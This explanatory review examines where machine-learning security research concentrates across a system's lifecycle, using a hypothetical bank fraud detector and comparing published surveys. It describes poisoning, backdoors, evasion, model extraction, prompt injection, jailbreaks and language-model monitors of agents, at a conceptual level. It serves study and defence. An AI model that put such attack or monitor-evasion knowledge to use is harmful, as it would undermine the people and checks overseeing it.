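# Security gaps across the machine-learning lifecycle: development, deployment and monitoring compared with the academic focus on training

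## What are the stages of a machine-learning system's life, and what can go wrong at each?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a person wrote. The result is a model, which is a set of numbers, stored in a file, that turns an input such as a photograph or a card payment into an output such as a label or a score. A machine-learning system includes the model, the data, the code that prepares the data, the servers, the logs and the outside software they all depend on. An attacker can attack any of these parts while engineers build the system, while it serves users, or while staff monitor and update it.

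Adversarial machine learning is the academic field that studies attacks on models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2024), a review for the UK government, concludes that academic research "mostly overlooks development, deployment and monitoring". These are stages in a system's life, but authors define them differently, so it helps to see them in one example first.

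### A fraud detector, from plan to upkeep

A hypothetical bank wants software to spot fraudulent card payments. The danger to such software is real. Vassilev and colleagues cite evasion attacks on financial models and poisoning attacks on models for business data.

In the first stage, design, staff choose the task, which here is to give every payment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be fraud. They also choose the data (say, three years of past payments with the fraudulent ones marked), the kind of algorithm, and the defences to build in, such as a rule that very large payments always go to a human analyst. No model exists yet, so there is little for mathematical attacks to target, but there are already accounts, permissions, code repositories and contracts with suppliers. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the tools that automate the building and running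 of machine-learning systems, treats these early arrangements as a target in their own right. If an administrator gives a contractor too much access at this stage, the contractor will still have it when the customer data arrives.

In development, engineers build the system. A data pipeline collects the payment records and turns each one into a row of numbers called features: the amount, the hour, and the distance from the cardholder's last purchase. Each row carries a label, fraud or honest. A training run then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. Engineers test the trained model on payments they kept out of training and save it as a model file.

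By this stage, an attacker could steal or tamper with the bank's records and labels, its training code, the notebooks in which data scientists experiment, the open-source packages they installed, and the model file. Data scientists and engineers have access to most of these, and the cloud provider may too. Outsiders who maintain the open-source packages can reach some of them remotely. Fraudsters can also influence the training data slightly, because it includes their past payments.

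Deployment puts the model file on a server, where serving software receives each payment, runs the model and returns a score. Suppose the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.9. The assets are now the server, the live copy of the model, the address that accepts requests and the keys that protect that address. Operations staff can log in to the machines. Anyone with a card can send input to the model by making a payment, and learns a little about the score from whether the shop's terminal approves or declines it.

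Then the bank has to keep the system working. This stage, monitoring, covers logs, alerts, software patches and the response when something breaks. It also covers retraining, because shoppers and thieves change their habits. A model that worked on last year's payments does worse on this year's, which engineers call drift. The new labels depend on which charges customers dispute, so people outside the bank determine part of the next model's training data.

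Different organisations may hold these assets. The UK technology ministry's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (DSIT, 2025) distinguishes the Developer who creates a model, the System Operator who runs it and the Data Custodian who controls the data. A bank that builds its own detector is both Developer and System Operator, while one that buys a detector is usually just the System Operator and may never see the training data or code on which its security depends.

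### Harm, access and the threat model

Security engineers usually describe harm in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone without permission learns something private, such as a customer's payment history or the model's parameters. (Specialists in attacks on models tend to call this "privacy".) Integrity fails when data or behaviour stops being trustworthy, as when the detector passes a payment it should block. Availability fails when people can't use the service when they need it. A flood of requests can cause that, and so can a corrupted model that blocks so many honest customers that the bank switches it off.

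A list of harms is of little use without a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they want, know and can access. One threat model for the detector might describe a thief with stolen card details who wants a single payment to go through and sees only approvals and refusals. Another might describe a contractor with a grudge who can edit training records. Limiting the number of payments a card can attempt would slow the thief but would not affect the contractor.

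Writing a threat model requires people who understand both the business and the technology, and firms may not have them. For DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), consultants interviewed five clients in insurance, banking and media. Some were unaware of the AI in their operations and the risks it brought. The others knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. Five interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they are a reason not to assume that a firm has written a threat model.

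Researchers pay particular attention to what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model the bank uses but not its parameters. An outsider who doesn't know how the bank turns a payment into numerical features can't easily calculate which change to the payment would help the attack.

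Martinez del Rincon and colleagues call the white-box assumption unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues accept that it is very strong but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. That defence seems sound as long as nobody reads a white-box success rate as a forecast. Attackers do sometimes get white-box access, which *Towards Secure MLOps* traces to insiders and compromised administrator credentials. Whether the bank faces a white-box attacker at deployment therefore depends partly on how well it guarded the model file during development.

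### The basic attacks

Write *f*(*x*) for the score that the model gives to a payment *x*. The bank blocks *x* when *f*(*x*) > 0.9.

Poisoning changes the training data, so training produces a different *f*. A gang might run fraudulent payments through cards it controls and never dispute them. The payments then enter the training set labelled as honest, and the model learns to classify similar ones as honest too. The attacker may want to get a few particular payments through (an attack on integrity) or to make the detector inaccurate overall (an attack on availability).

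A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Here the trigger could be an unusual combination of amount and merchant type that the attacker plants in training records labelled "honest". The detector works normally on every other payment, so routine accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to act twice, once to plant the trigger and again to present it, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training data and later inputs. Someone who can alter the training code can also plant a backdoor that way.

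In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone. The thief looks for a payment *x′* that still steals the money but for which *f*(*x′*) falls below 0.9, perhaps by choosing a different shop or a smaller sum. In the best-known demonstrations the input is an image, and the change is too small for a person to notice. An altered payment must instead remain a possible payment and still pay the thief. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar problem with network traffic, where methods designed for images fail because they produce inputs that could not exist. They also report that a recent black-box attack typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an image service, but that many payments on a stolen card would be conspicuous.

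In model extraction, an attacker copies the detector by submitting many payments, recording the scores and training an imitation on the pairs. The attacker can't get an exact copy, but an imitation that scores payments in much the same way lets them test ways to evade the detector without the bank noticing the failed attempts.

Two further attacks target the privacy of people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Training reduces the model's loss on the records it was trained on, so in one simple version the attacker computes the loss on a record and guesses "member" if it is lower than the average loss on the training examples. For the bank, a correct guess could reveal that a given person was a customer. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct a representative example of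 a class in the training data, such as the typical payment of a fraud victim, but cannot directly recover any actual customer's record.

Language models are vulnerable to all of these and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

### Two ways of dividing time

Researchers tend to divide a model's life into training, when its parameters change, and inference, when they stay fixed and the model turns inputs into outputs. Engineers instead divide the life of the whole system into design, development, deployment and monitoring.

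The vocabulary makes the two easy to mix up. Vassilev and colleagues speak of a "training stage" and a "deployment stage", but by the second they mean only the time when a trained model makes predictions on new data. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues place evasion in the "testing phase", by which they also mean inference, whereas the bank's engineers use "testing" for work they do before release.

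Training and inference don't correspond neatly to development and deployment. Inference happens during development, when engineers test the model on payments held back from training, and then throughout deployment. Training happens during development and again whenever the bank retrains the model, so a training-time attack can come long after launch. Attackers once tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails, which was possible because Google kept updating the filter on the mail it received.

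Evasion shows the opposite mismatch, because an attack can be classed under deployment even if it was only carried out in a laboratory. For example, a research group might download a public set of card payments, train its own fraud detector on a laboratory computer and use its full access to the parameters to calculate changes that bring fraudulent payments under the detector's threshold. This is an inference-time attack on the kind of model that banks deploy. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022), a survey that sorts attacks by stage, lists the evasion attacks in its tables under "system deployment", and this one would be listed there too.

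However, the imagined study doesn't test a deployed system. The laboratory detector has no fixed rules running beside it, no limit on how many payments one card can attempt, no analyst who phones the customer, and no log to review. The bank learns from the study that its model probably has a weakness, but not whether a thief could use it at a shop till. Some researchers do attack live services. Chen and Babar, for example, describe evasion attacks on Google's commercial image classifier. But readers can't tell from the word "deployment" alone whether a study tested a live system or a laboratory model.

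### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Even authors who follow the system's lifecycle divide it differently. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues use four stages: design, development, deployment and monitoring. Chen and Babar use five: problem definition, data management, model construction, system deployment and system maintenance. *Towards Secure MLOps* uses three groups and puts everything after the model's evaluation under "operations". DSIT's code of practice also has five phases, but its last is the system's end of life. DSIT acknowledges in the code that there is "no consistent view in international frameworks" of what makes up the lifecycle.

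The end-of-life phase is easy to forget. If the bank retires its detector and leaves the model file on an old backup drive, whoever finds the drive can still run membership inference on the model. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, a report on a later review for the UK government, lists model disposal among five areas that need more study.

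These differences affect any count of papers or incidents by stage. Suppose someone tampers with a public dataset before the bank downloads it. DSIT's risk assessment puts data gathering in design, Chen and Babar have a separate stage for data, and many engineers would count it as part of development. Classification can be unreliable even within one scheme. Chen and Babar list one membership inference attack under model construction, although the attacker needs only the labels that a finished model returns.

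If design covers the choice of data, and development its collection and preparation, the fraud detector's exposure across the four stages looks like this:

| Stage | State of the model | Main assets | Who can reach them | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None yet | Plans, permissions, code repositories, supplier contracts | Managers, administrators, contractors | Theft or misuse of accounts; tampering with a data source before the bank selects it |
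| Development | Training, with inference during tests | Payment records, labels, training code, notebooks, outside packages, model file | Data scientists, engineers, cloud provider, package maintainers; fraudsters through their past payments | Poisoning; planting a backdoor; tampering with code or packages; theft of the model file |
| Deployment | Inference | Server, serving software, live model, request address, access keys | Operations staff; cardholders and shops through payments | Evasion; triggering a backdoor; extraction; membership inference; model inversion; overload; break-ins to the server |
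| Monitoring | Inference, with training at each update | Logs, alerts, dispute records, retraining pipeline | Operations staff, fraud analysts; customers through payments and disputes | Poisoning through retraining; tampering with logs or alerts; theft of logged data |

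## Which stages has research neglected, and how do we know?

To learn which stages researchers neglect, someone has to collect papers, sort them by stage and count them. The claim that academics mostly overlook development, deployment and monitoring comes from one survey, by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast. Several other surveys help to check it, although they were written for different purposes.

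### What the Belfast team did

The team looked for English-language work on the security of AI from 2013 through 2023. They chose 2013 because they date the field from a paper on adversarial attacks from that year. They counted only threats from a deliberate attacker, which excluded accidents and biased models. They searched the bibliographic databases Scopus and Web of Science for academic papers, and Google and Google Scholar for everything else.

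They screened about 18,000 publications. They removed duplicates and irrelevant results, and kept academic papers only from leading conferences and journals. This left 415 documents to analyse: 323 academic papers, 31 industry reports and white papers, 41 documents from standards organisations and 20 from governments.

The academic papers tested attacks and defences in laboratories, on public datasets and well-known models, and most dealt only with image recognition. In 25% of the papers the attacker could easily interfere with training, and 60% presented white-box attacks. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found no evaluation "in the wild", meaning on a system in real use, and no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences. Hardly any papers gave engineers specific guidance.

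From this the team conclude that most research and guidance is about designing secure AI, and that academics in particular overlook development, deployment and monitoring. They say that standards organisations, government agencies, non-profits and companies are filling the gap. But they also found that most standards concentrate on design, and they name only one standard for each of the three later stages.

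### A conclusion without a count

The review contains counts of papers by year, institution and search term, but not by stage, so a reader can't tell whether "mostly overlooks" means that 5% or 30% of the papers deal with deployment. The team also list the four stages without explaining which activities belong to each.

This matters most for development, which included training when the bank built its fraud detector. If an attacker interferes with training in a quarter of the papers, then at least that many deal with part of development, and it seems odd to say that academics overlook development.

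Martinez del Rincon and colleagues were probably thinking of what a paper contributes. On that view, a paper about a new poisoning attack or a training method that resists it contributes to the design of secure models, regardless of when the attacker would act. A paper contributes to development or deployment only if it helps people build or run systems. The researchers describe their study's limits in terms that fit this reading, referring to academic input on "guidance and recommendations for developers, engineers and for deployment".

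If that is what they meant, the finding is narrower than it first appears. It is about how little advice academics give to the people who build and run systems, and the near absence of guidance in the 323 papers is good evidence for this. We can infer much less from it about which attacks academics study.

### How far the search produced the result

The team lists 30 search terms for academic papers. A few are general, such as "AI", "security" and "machine learning". Nearly all the others name a kind of attack or defence, such as "poisoning attacks", "model extraction" or "differential privacy" (a way of adding noise so that a model reveals less about any one person's data). The list has no terms for deployment, serving software, supply chains, logging, monitoring, drift or incident response.

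The team don't explain how they combined their search terms, so the general ones could still have found a paper on flaws in serving software. But their chart of attack papers has columns only for threat models and seven kinds of attack, so a paper about tampering with logs would have had no obvious place in it.

To find non-academic documents, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues paired the phrase "AI security" with words such as "reports", "framework", "standards" and "tools", which is a good way to find broad guidance. Their search for academic work relied mainly on the names of algorithms. Some of the contrast between academics who study algorithms and organisations that write guidance must come from this difference in search terms.

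The choice of venues had a similar effect. The review lists conferences and journals in machine learning and computer security, plus "other first quartile venues", but no software engineering conference, where one might expect to find studies of how firms build and maintain these systems. The team accept that their focus on top venues "may overlook a substantial body of research" and that this may particularly affect what they say about guidance and deployment. They say an extra Google search reduced the problem, but they also say they used Google "exclusively for documents beyond academic research publications", so it could not have recovered the academic papers they missed.

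Counts from literature surveys often reflect what the surveyors were looking for. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists how many attack papers and defence papers various surveys cite. Two of these surveys have opposite ratios, and neither ratio describes the field as a whole. A survey of certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that a model resists small changes to its inputs) cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. A survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers.

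The Belfast method could therefore have produced much of the Belfast finding by itself, though the finding may still be right. A fairer test would be a survey that looked for problems at every stage.

### Sorting another survey's papers by stage

Chen and Babar come close to providing one. They wanted to know how to develop machine-learning software securely, and their lifecycle has separate stages for deployment and maintenance. They searched Google Scholar, the computer science database DBLP and the wider web, including slides and reports. They combined words such as "vulnerability", "privacy" and "attack" with phrases such as "learning based system", and then followed citations backwards and forwards.

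They ended up with 141 papers, 52 of them on threats. They group these 52 by the attacker's target, with 15 papers on data, 30 on models and 7 on the surrounding system. Their tables also give an "attack stage" for each paper, but they don't count the papers at each stage. Counting them gives the following result.

| Attack stage | Data papers | Model papers | System papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
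| Problem definition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data management | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Model construction | 2 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| System deployment | 4 | 19 | 3 | 26 |
| System maintenance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 30 | 7 | 51 |

(The total is 51 and not 52 because the table of data papers has 14 rows, although the text counts 15.)

Chen and Babar's tables list 26 papers on deployment, more than on any other stage. Data management and model construction have 24 between them, although Chen and Babar write that current attacks focus mainly on those two stages.

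This also seems to contradict the Belfast finding, but mostly because it counts inference-time attacks as deployment research. Half the papers concern deployment, and 20 of those 26 are about evading a trained model, copying it, or using it to learn something private about its training data. These attacks belong to deployment only in the loose sense that an attacker would carry them out after launch.

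Only three of the 26 concern the software and hardware that run a model. In one, the attacker overwrites parts of a running model in the computer's memory. In another, the attacker exploits a memory bug in an outside library that a Microsoft machine-learning toolkit relied on. In the third, the attacker reconstructs a model by reading unencrypted traffic on its way to the graphics card. Of the remaining three papers, two present methods for finding backdoors in a model, and one examines malicious training code that makes a model memorise its users' data. That last attack would belong to development under most definitions.

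The only maintenance paper is about a backdoor in a model that its owner retrains periodically, so it is also a poisoning paper. None of the 51 rows lists an attack on logs, alerts or the tools that detect drift.

The numbers are small, and Chen and Babar chose some of the papers as examples, so the percentages could easily differ in a larger sample. But a few misclassified papers would not explain a ratio of 26 to 1. A broader search therefore supports the same conclusion as the Belfast review about monitoring, and about deployment too if the word means the running system.

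It leads to a different conclusion about real-world testing. At least nine of the 26 deployment papers describe attacks that researchers ran against a commercial platform, service or app, including machine-learning services from Amazon and Google and ten Android apps. The Belfast statement that nobody had evaluated anything under real-world conditions may hold for defences, but it is too strong if it also covers attacks.

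### Do academics concentrate on training?

The Belfast review's figures don't show that academics study attacks on training and ignore what happens afterwards. The 25% figure covers papers in which the attacker can easily interfere with training. It is far from a majority, though it isn't exactly the share of training-time attacks, because it would leave out a poisoning study that gave the attacker more limited access.

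The 60% figure describes what the attacker knows and doesn't show when they attack. A white-box attack can happen months after training has finished. A paper can also belong to both groups if its attacker poisons the training data with full knowledge of the model.

Other surveys show a similar pattern. In Chen and Babar's tables, 24 papers concern data management or model construction, and three of those are about inferring private information rather than corrupting what the model learns. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) listed seven kinds of attack on stages from raw data collection to retraining. They found that most of the research they reviewed was about four of them: poisoning, attacks on the learning algorithm, evasion and model stealing. The last two target a trained model. Attacks on two stages before training,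 raw data collection and the conversion of data into features, were among those that got less attention.

These papers all focus on the model, during or after training. *Towards Secure MLOps* observes that researchers usually study one family of attacks at a time in a controlled setting, and rarely ask how an attack would unfold across the whole lifecycle. This is the judgement of people who know the literature, but they don't support it with a count of studies.

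Researchers can study many inference-time attacks and still learn little about deployment, as the earlier example of the laboratory fraud detector showed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the standard measure of a neural network's robustness as the percentage of maliciously modified test examples that the network still classifies correctly.

The paper was written by people who had evaluated the security of complete systems in use and found that attackers had methods other than adversarial examples. According to the paper, it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to real deployments of image recognition, or to other kinds of machine learning.

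A shortage of attacks to study doesn't explain why research has neglected deployment and monitoring. *Towards Secure MLOps* draws on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The paper's main table lists 29 techniques, with 6 in design and setup, 9 in model development and 14 in operations, which covers both deployment and monitoring. For 26 of them, the paper cites a real incident or a demonstration. The table counts techniques rather than papers, so it can't show where academics publish, but it does show that operations offers at least as much material as either earlier stage.

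The three techniques without an example all belong to operations. One of them, flooding a system with junk data until people stop trusting its results, is the closest thing in the table to an attack on monitoring. The next section discusses why researchers concentrate on models anyway.

### What has changed since 2023

The Belfast search ended in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers have since written a great deal about attacks on language models, but nobody appears to have repeated the Belfast study on the newer work. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) labeled papers by eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, but they aimed for "systematization rather than exhaustive bibliometrics" and published no totals. The available counts are partial, and each has its own bias.

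The largest of these studies, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), covers 932 papers about attacks on language models, dated from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. The researchers had a language model extract every inference-time attack, meaning one that works through the inputs of a trained model, and found such attacks in 863 of the papers. After merging duplicates, they counted 2,521 distinct inference-time attacks. They set aside 414 types of training-time attack that also turned up.

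The true ratio is probably less lopsided. The papers came from a security database whose makers don't publish their selection criteria, and the language model was instructed to reject training-time techniques. When Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against the references of another survey, they found that theirs included only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers. Still, the database does cover poisoning, and 863 papers out of 932 is far from what we would expect if the field concentrated on training.

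Training-time research hasn't disappeared, though. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found 65 papers on its subject.

The focus of inference-time research has begun to shift. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks that Iyer and colleagues recorded were meant to get past a model's safety training, usually by jailbreaking it, or getting it to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, while the share of attacks that take over a model's tools or the system around it had risen from 5% to 16%.

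Only 49 of the papers describe attacks on availability, which disrupt a service or run up its costs, while 712 describe jailbreaks. None of the six public test suites that Iyer and colleagues examined includes an attack on availability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also identify availability as a neglected subject. A bank with a customer service chatbot may worry more about an attacker who triples its bill or takes the service down than about one who gets the chatbot to write something rude.

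The rise in attacks on tools comes from research on agents, which are systems that let a language model take actions such as sending email or running code. A successful attack on an agent often depends on which documents the model reads, which tools it can use and what permissions those tools have. Researchers who study agents therefore have to examine the software around the model as well as the model itself.

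There are now enough papers on agent security to support several reviews. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) covers 128 papers and other works from 2023 to October 2025, including 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found 37 papers about prompt injection attacks alone. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 30 papers concern injection, more than any other kind of attack. Another 18 concern other ways of manipulating an agent, such as misusing its tools, and 15 concern poisoning and extraction.

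The reviewers searched for work on agents, so these figures show that such work exists but not what share of all security research it makes up. They do suggest that the Belfast description of academic work is out of date. A paper on how a malicious email can take over an office assistant is about a system and its permissions, even if the experiment takes place in a laboratory.

Researchers have often not tested a defence directly against the attack it is meant to address. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) collected 284 attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources, and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of these cases (42%), and coverage was strong in only 32. The gaps included attacks with a delayed effect and the period after an attacker has already got in, both situations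 in which an organisation relies on its monitoring.

A broader count suggests that research on safety and reliability also focuses mostly on the stages before release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, both of which mostly happen before release. Two language models sorted the papers on testing and classed only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems after release, though both left many papers unclassified.

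Strauss and colleagues also report that just 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones cover high-risk areas of deployment. These figures are less relevant than they seem, because they come from searching titles and abstracts for words connected with subjects such as medicine, finance and misinformation. The search can count a paper that mentions hospitals but doesn't study a system used in one, and it might miss a study of live chatbot traffic that uses none of the words. They also counted papers on topics other than security.

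### Has monitoring gained?

Research on monitoring has grown, but most of it is about whether a model still works despite drift, not about attackers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reviewed 100 formal academic studies and 36 items of grey literature, such as preprints, blogs and tool documentation. The number of studies has risen since 2019, and the grey literature has grown sharply since 2023. Work on drift is useful for security, because a sudden fall in accuracy may be the first sign of an attack, but the literature doesn't cover whether an attacker could fool the monitor.

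Even the ordinary engineering research has gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found that earlier reviews mostly covered only particular aspects of monitoring, particular industries or the formal literature. It included only systems in production, on the grounds that monitoring in experiments differs significantly from monitoring in real use. If that is right, laboratory studies of monitoring have the same weakness as laboratory studies of evasion.

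Monitoring has also become a common defence in research on agents. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, 10 papers use a language model that monitors the agent's actions as their main defence against manipulation, more than use any other. That is a change from the Belfast review, where nearly all the defences alter the model, its inputs or its training. But watching the agent is only one part of monitoring in organisations, which also includes logs, patches, retraining and incident response.

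Strauss and colleagues call monitoring based on telemetry (the records a live system produces as it runs) "virtually unresearched", and found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their whole collection. The companies that run AI services hold most of the telemetry, so outsiders have little of it to study.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, gathered 93 threats: 26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They found that attackers most often targeted testing, inference, training and data collection. Monitoring was not among the most targeted stages. Since more than half the threats come from research papers, this could mean that attackers rarely target monitoring or only that researchers rarely study attacks on it.

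The survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gives a little evidence of the same kind. For seven of their eight stages, they cite research on the attacks or the defences. For the eighth, which covers deployment, monitoring and maintenance, they recommend detailed logs, spending limits and a response plan for each type of incident, but cite no research. They chose representative papers and didn't try to find them all, so an absence from their references proves little.

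## Why does research cluster where it does, and do real attacks follow it?

Academics have mostly studied models and paid much less attention to the software that runs them and the staff who monitor them. Four explanations are plausible, though the evidence for each is patchy: attacks on models take few resources to study, production systems are closed to outsiders, leading venues prefer new methods, and companies rarely disclose attacks.

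### Cheap experiments and closed systems

A researcher can study evasion with a public dataset, a public model and one computer. Free toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox generate the altered inputs. But a researcher who wants to study how a bank watches its fraud detector would need the bank's logs and permission to publish findings from them.

Security researchers admit that they rely heavily on the laboratory. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. Laboratory-only evaluation was at least partly a problem in more than half of them. Of the 49 authors of these papers who replied to a survey, 92% agreed that the problem is frequent in the field. They were building security tools, not attacking models, so the evidence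 is indirect, but people who attack models face the same shortage of realistic data.

One experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how convenient data can mislead. In a large public collection of Android apps, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while many of the malicious ones come from Chinese app stores. The researchers trained a malware detector on this kind of mix, and it caught 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 85%. Google Play's web address was one of the detector's strongest signs of a harmless app, so it had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

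Production systems are also hard to imitate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes Facebook's spam detection system, in which several layers each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many test messages to see what gets through. Deep learning is most useful at the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer learns little from any one attempt. An academic who trains a single neural network to detect spam reproduces only a small part of such a system.

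However, lack of access to closed systems is a good explanation for the scarcity of research on monitoring, but a weak one for the scarcity of research on the software that runs models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for Microsoft, and 16 of the organisations built their models with public frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which anyone can download and examine for flaws.

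### Do venues reward new methods?

Researchers neglect software flaws, perhaps because they prefer new methods. A flaw in a server program usually affects only that program and disappears once someone fixes it, whereas a new evasion algorithm may work on many models and gives other researchers something to improve.

The published papers fit this explanation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttackBench* that researchers keep proposing new evasion attacks and show that each outperforms earlier ones, but under different experimental conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted the cost of people's time.

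None of this shows that reviewers reject studies of operations. Showing that would require examining rejected papers, and perhaps few researchers write such studies in the first place. Researchers who want novelty can also find it outside the laboratory. In a talk urging colleagues to attack real systems, Carlini (2021) pointed out that these systems offer new problems. For example, an attacker can hardly query a real malware detector and doesn't know how it turns a file into features.

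The remaining explanation is that companies keep quiet about attacks. Researchers can't study incidents they never hear about, so several teams have asked practitioners directly.

### What practitioners say

Kumar and colleagues spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each organisation. Most of the organisations were large and worked in sensitive fields such as health care and cybersecurity. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) contrasted a figure of almost 90% unprepared, apparently from this survey, with the more than 2,300 papers researchers had written on the subject in six years.

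The interviewers also asked which of 11 listed attacks would hurt the organisation most. Ten people chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. Most of the listed attacks were ones that academics had already named, so these answers may not show that companies and academics had the same worries. When people described their work in their own words, they talked about ordinary intrusions. One security analyst was mainly concerned about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

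A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), avoided the problem by asking 139 practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. The researchers tagged 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning and 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control. They tagged 52 more as worries about data, many of them too vague to classify.

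In the same survey, 24 people (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Six others described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Three of the five cases are doubtful or vague. Two involved driverless cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other two cases are clearer, and neither required an algorithm from a research paper. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to work out how to do well in it. In the other, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

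The respondents volunteered, and some came from an online community for users of a toolkit for attacking and defending models, so they may have been unusually aware of the subject. The 17.3% is not a reliable estimate for industry as a whole. However, a smaller study had a similar result. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems through 15 interviews at European start-ups.

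Most of this evidence predates the spread of language models, and the newer work is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. Concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though a sample this small is weak evidence at best.

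### How much access do outsiders have?

Practitioners usually know who can access their systems, even if they can be wrong about threats. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see and change, and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, and 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. If the attacker doesn't need to see the model, the figure rises to 34.6%. Yet most papers in the Belfast review presented white-box attacks.

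Many black-box attacks also assume unusual access. The table compares how many queries respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed. (Another 19.1% of respondents didn't answer.)

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow it | Evasion attacks that need it | Model-stealing attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
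| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – | – |

Most companies allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most researchers design attacks for the range in between. This mismatch doesn't matter where queries are unlimited, since an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works there. But more than a third of these systems allow too few queries for attacks that rely on them.

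Among respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders couldn't access their training data. Of 16 poisoning papers that the team used for comparison, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more.

However, attackers also have indirect routes. Among respondents whose training data was closed, more than 40% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning they trained it further on their own data. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the original model doesn't need the company's data. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 12 studied this situation, so research has covered this common practice reasonably well.

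The survey measures only the access that companies give to outsiders, so the 4.1% leaves out insiders and intruders with stolen passwords.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

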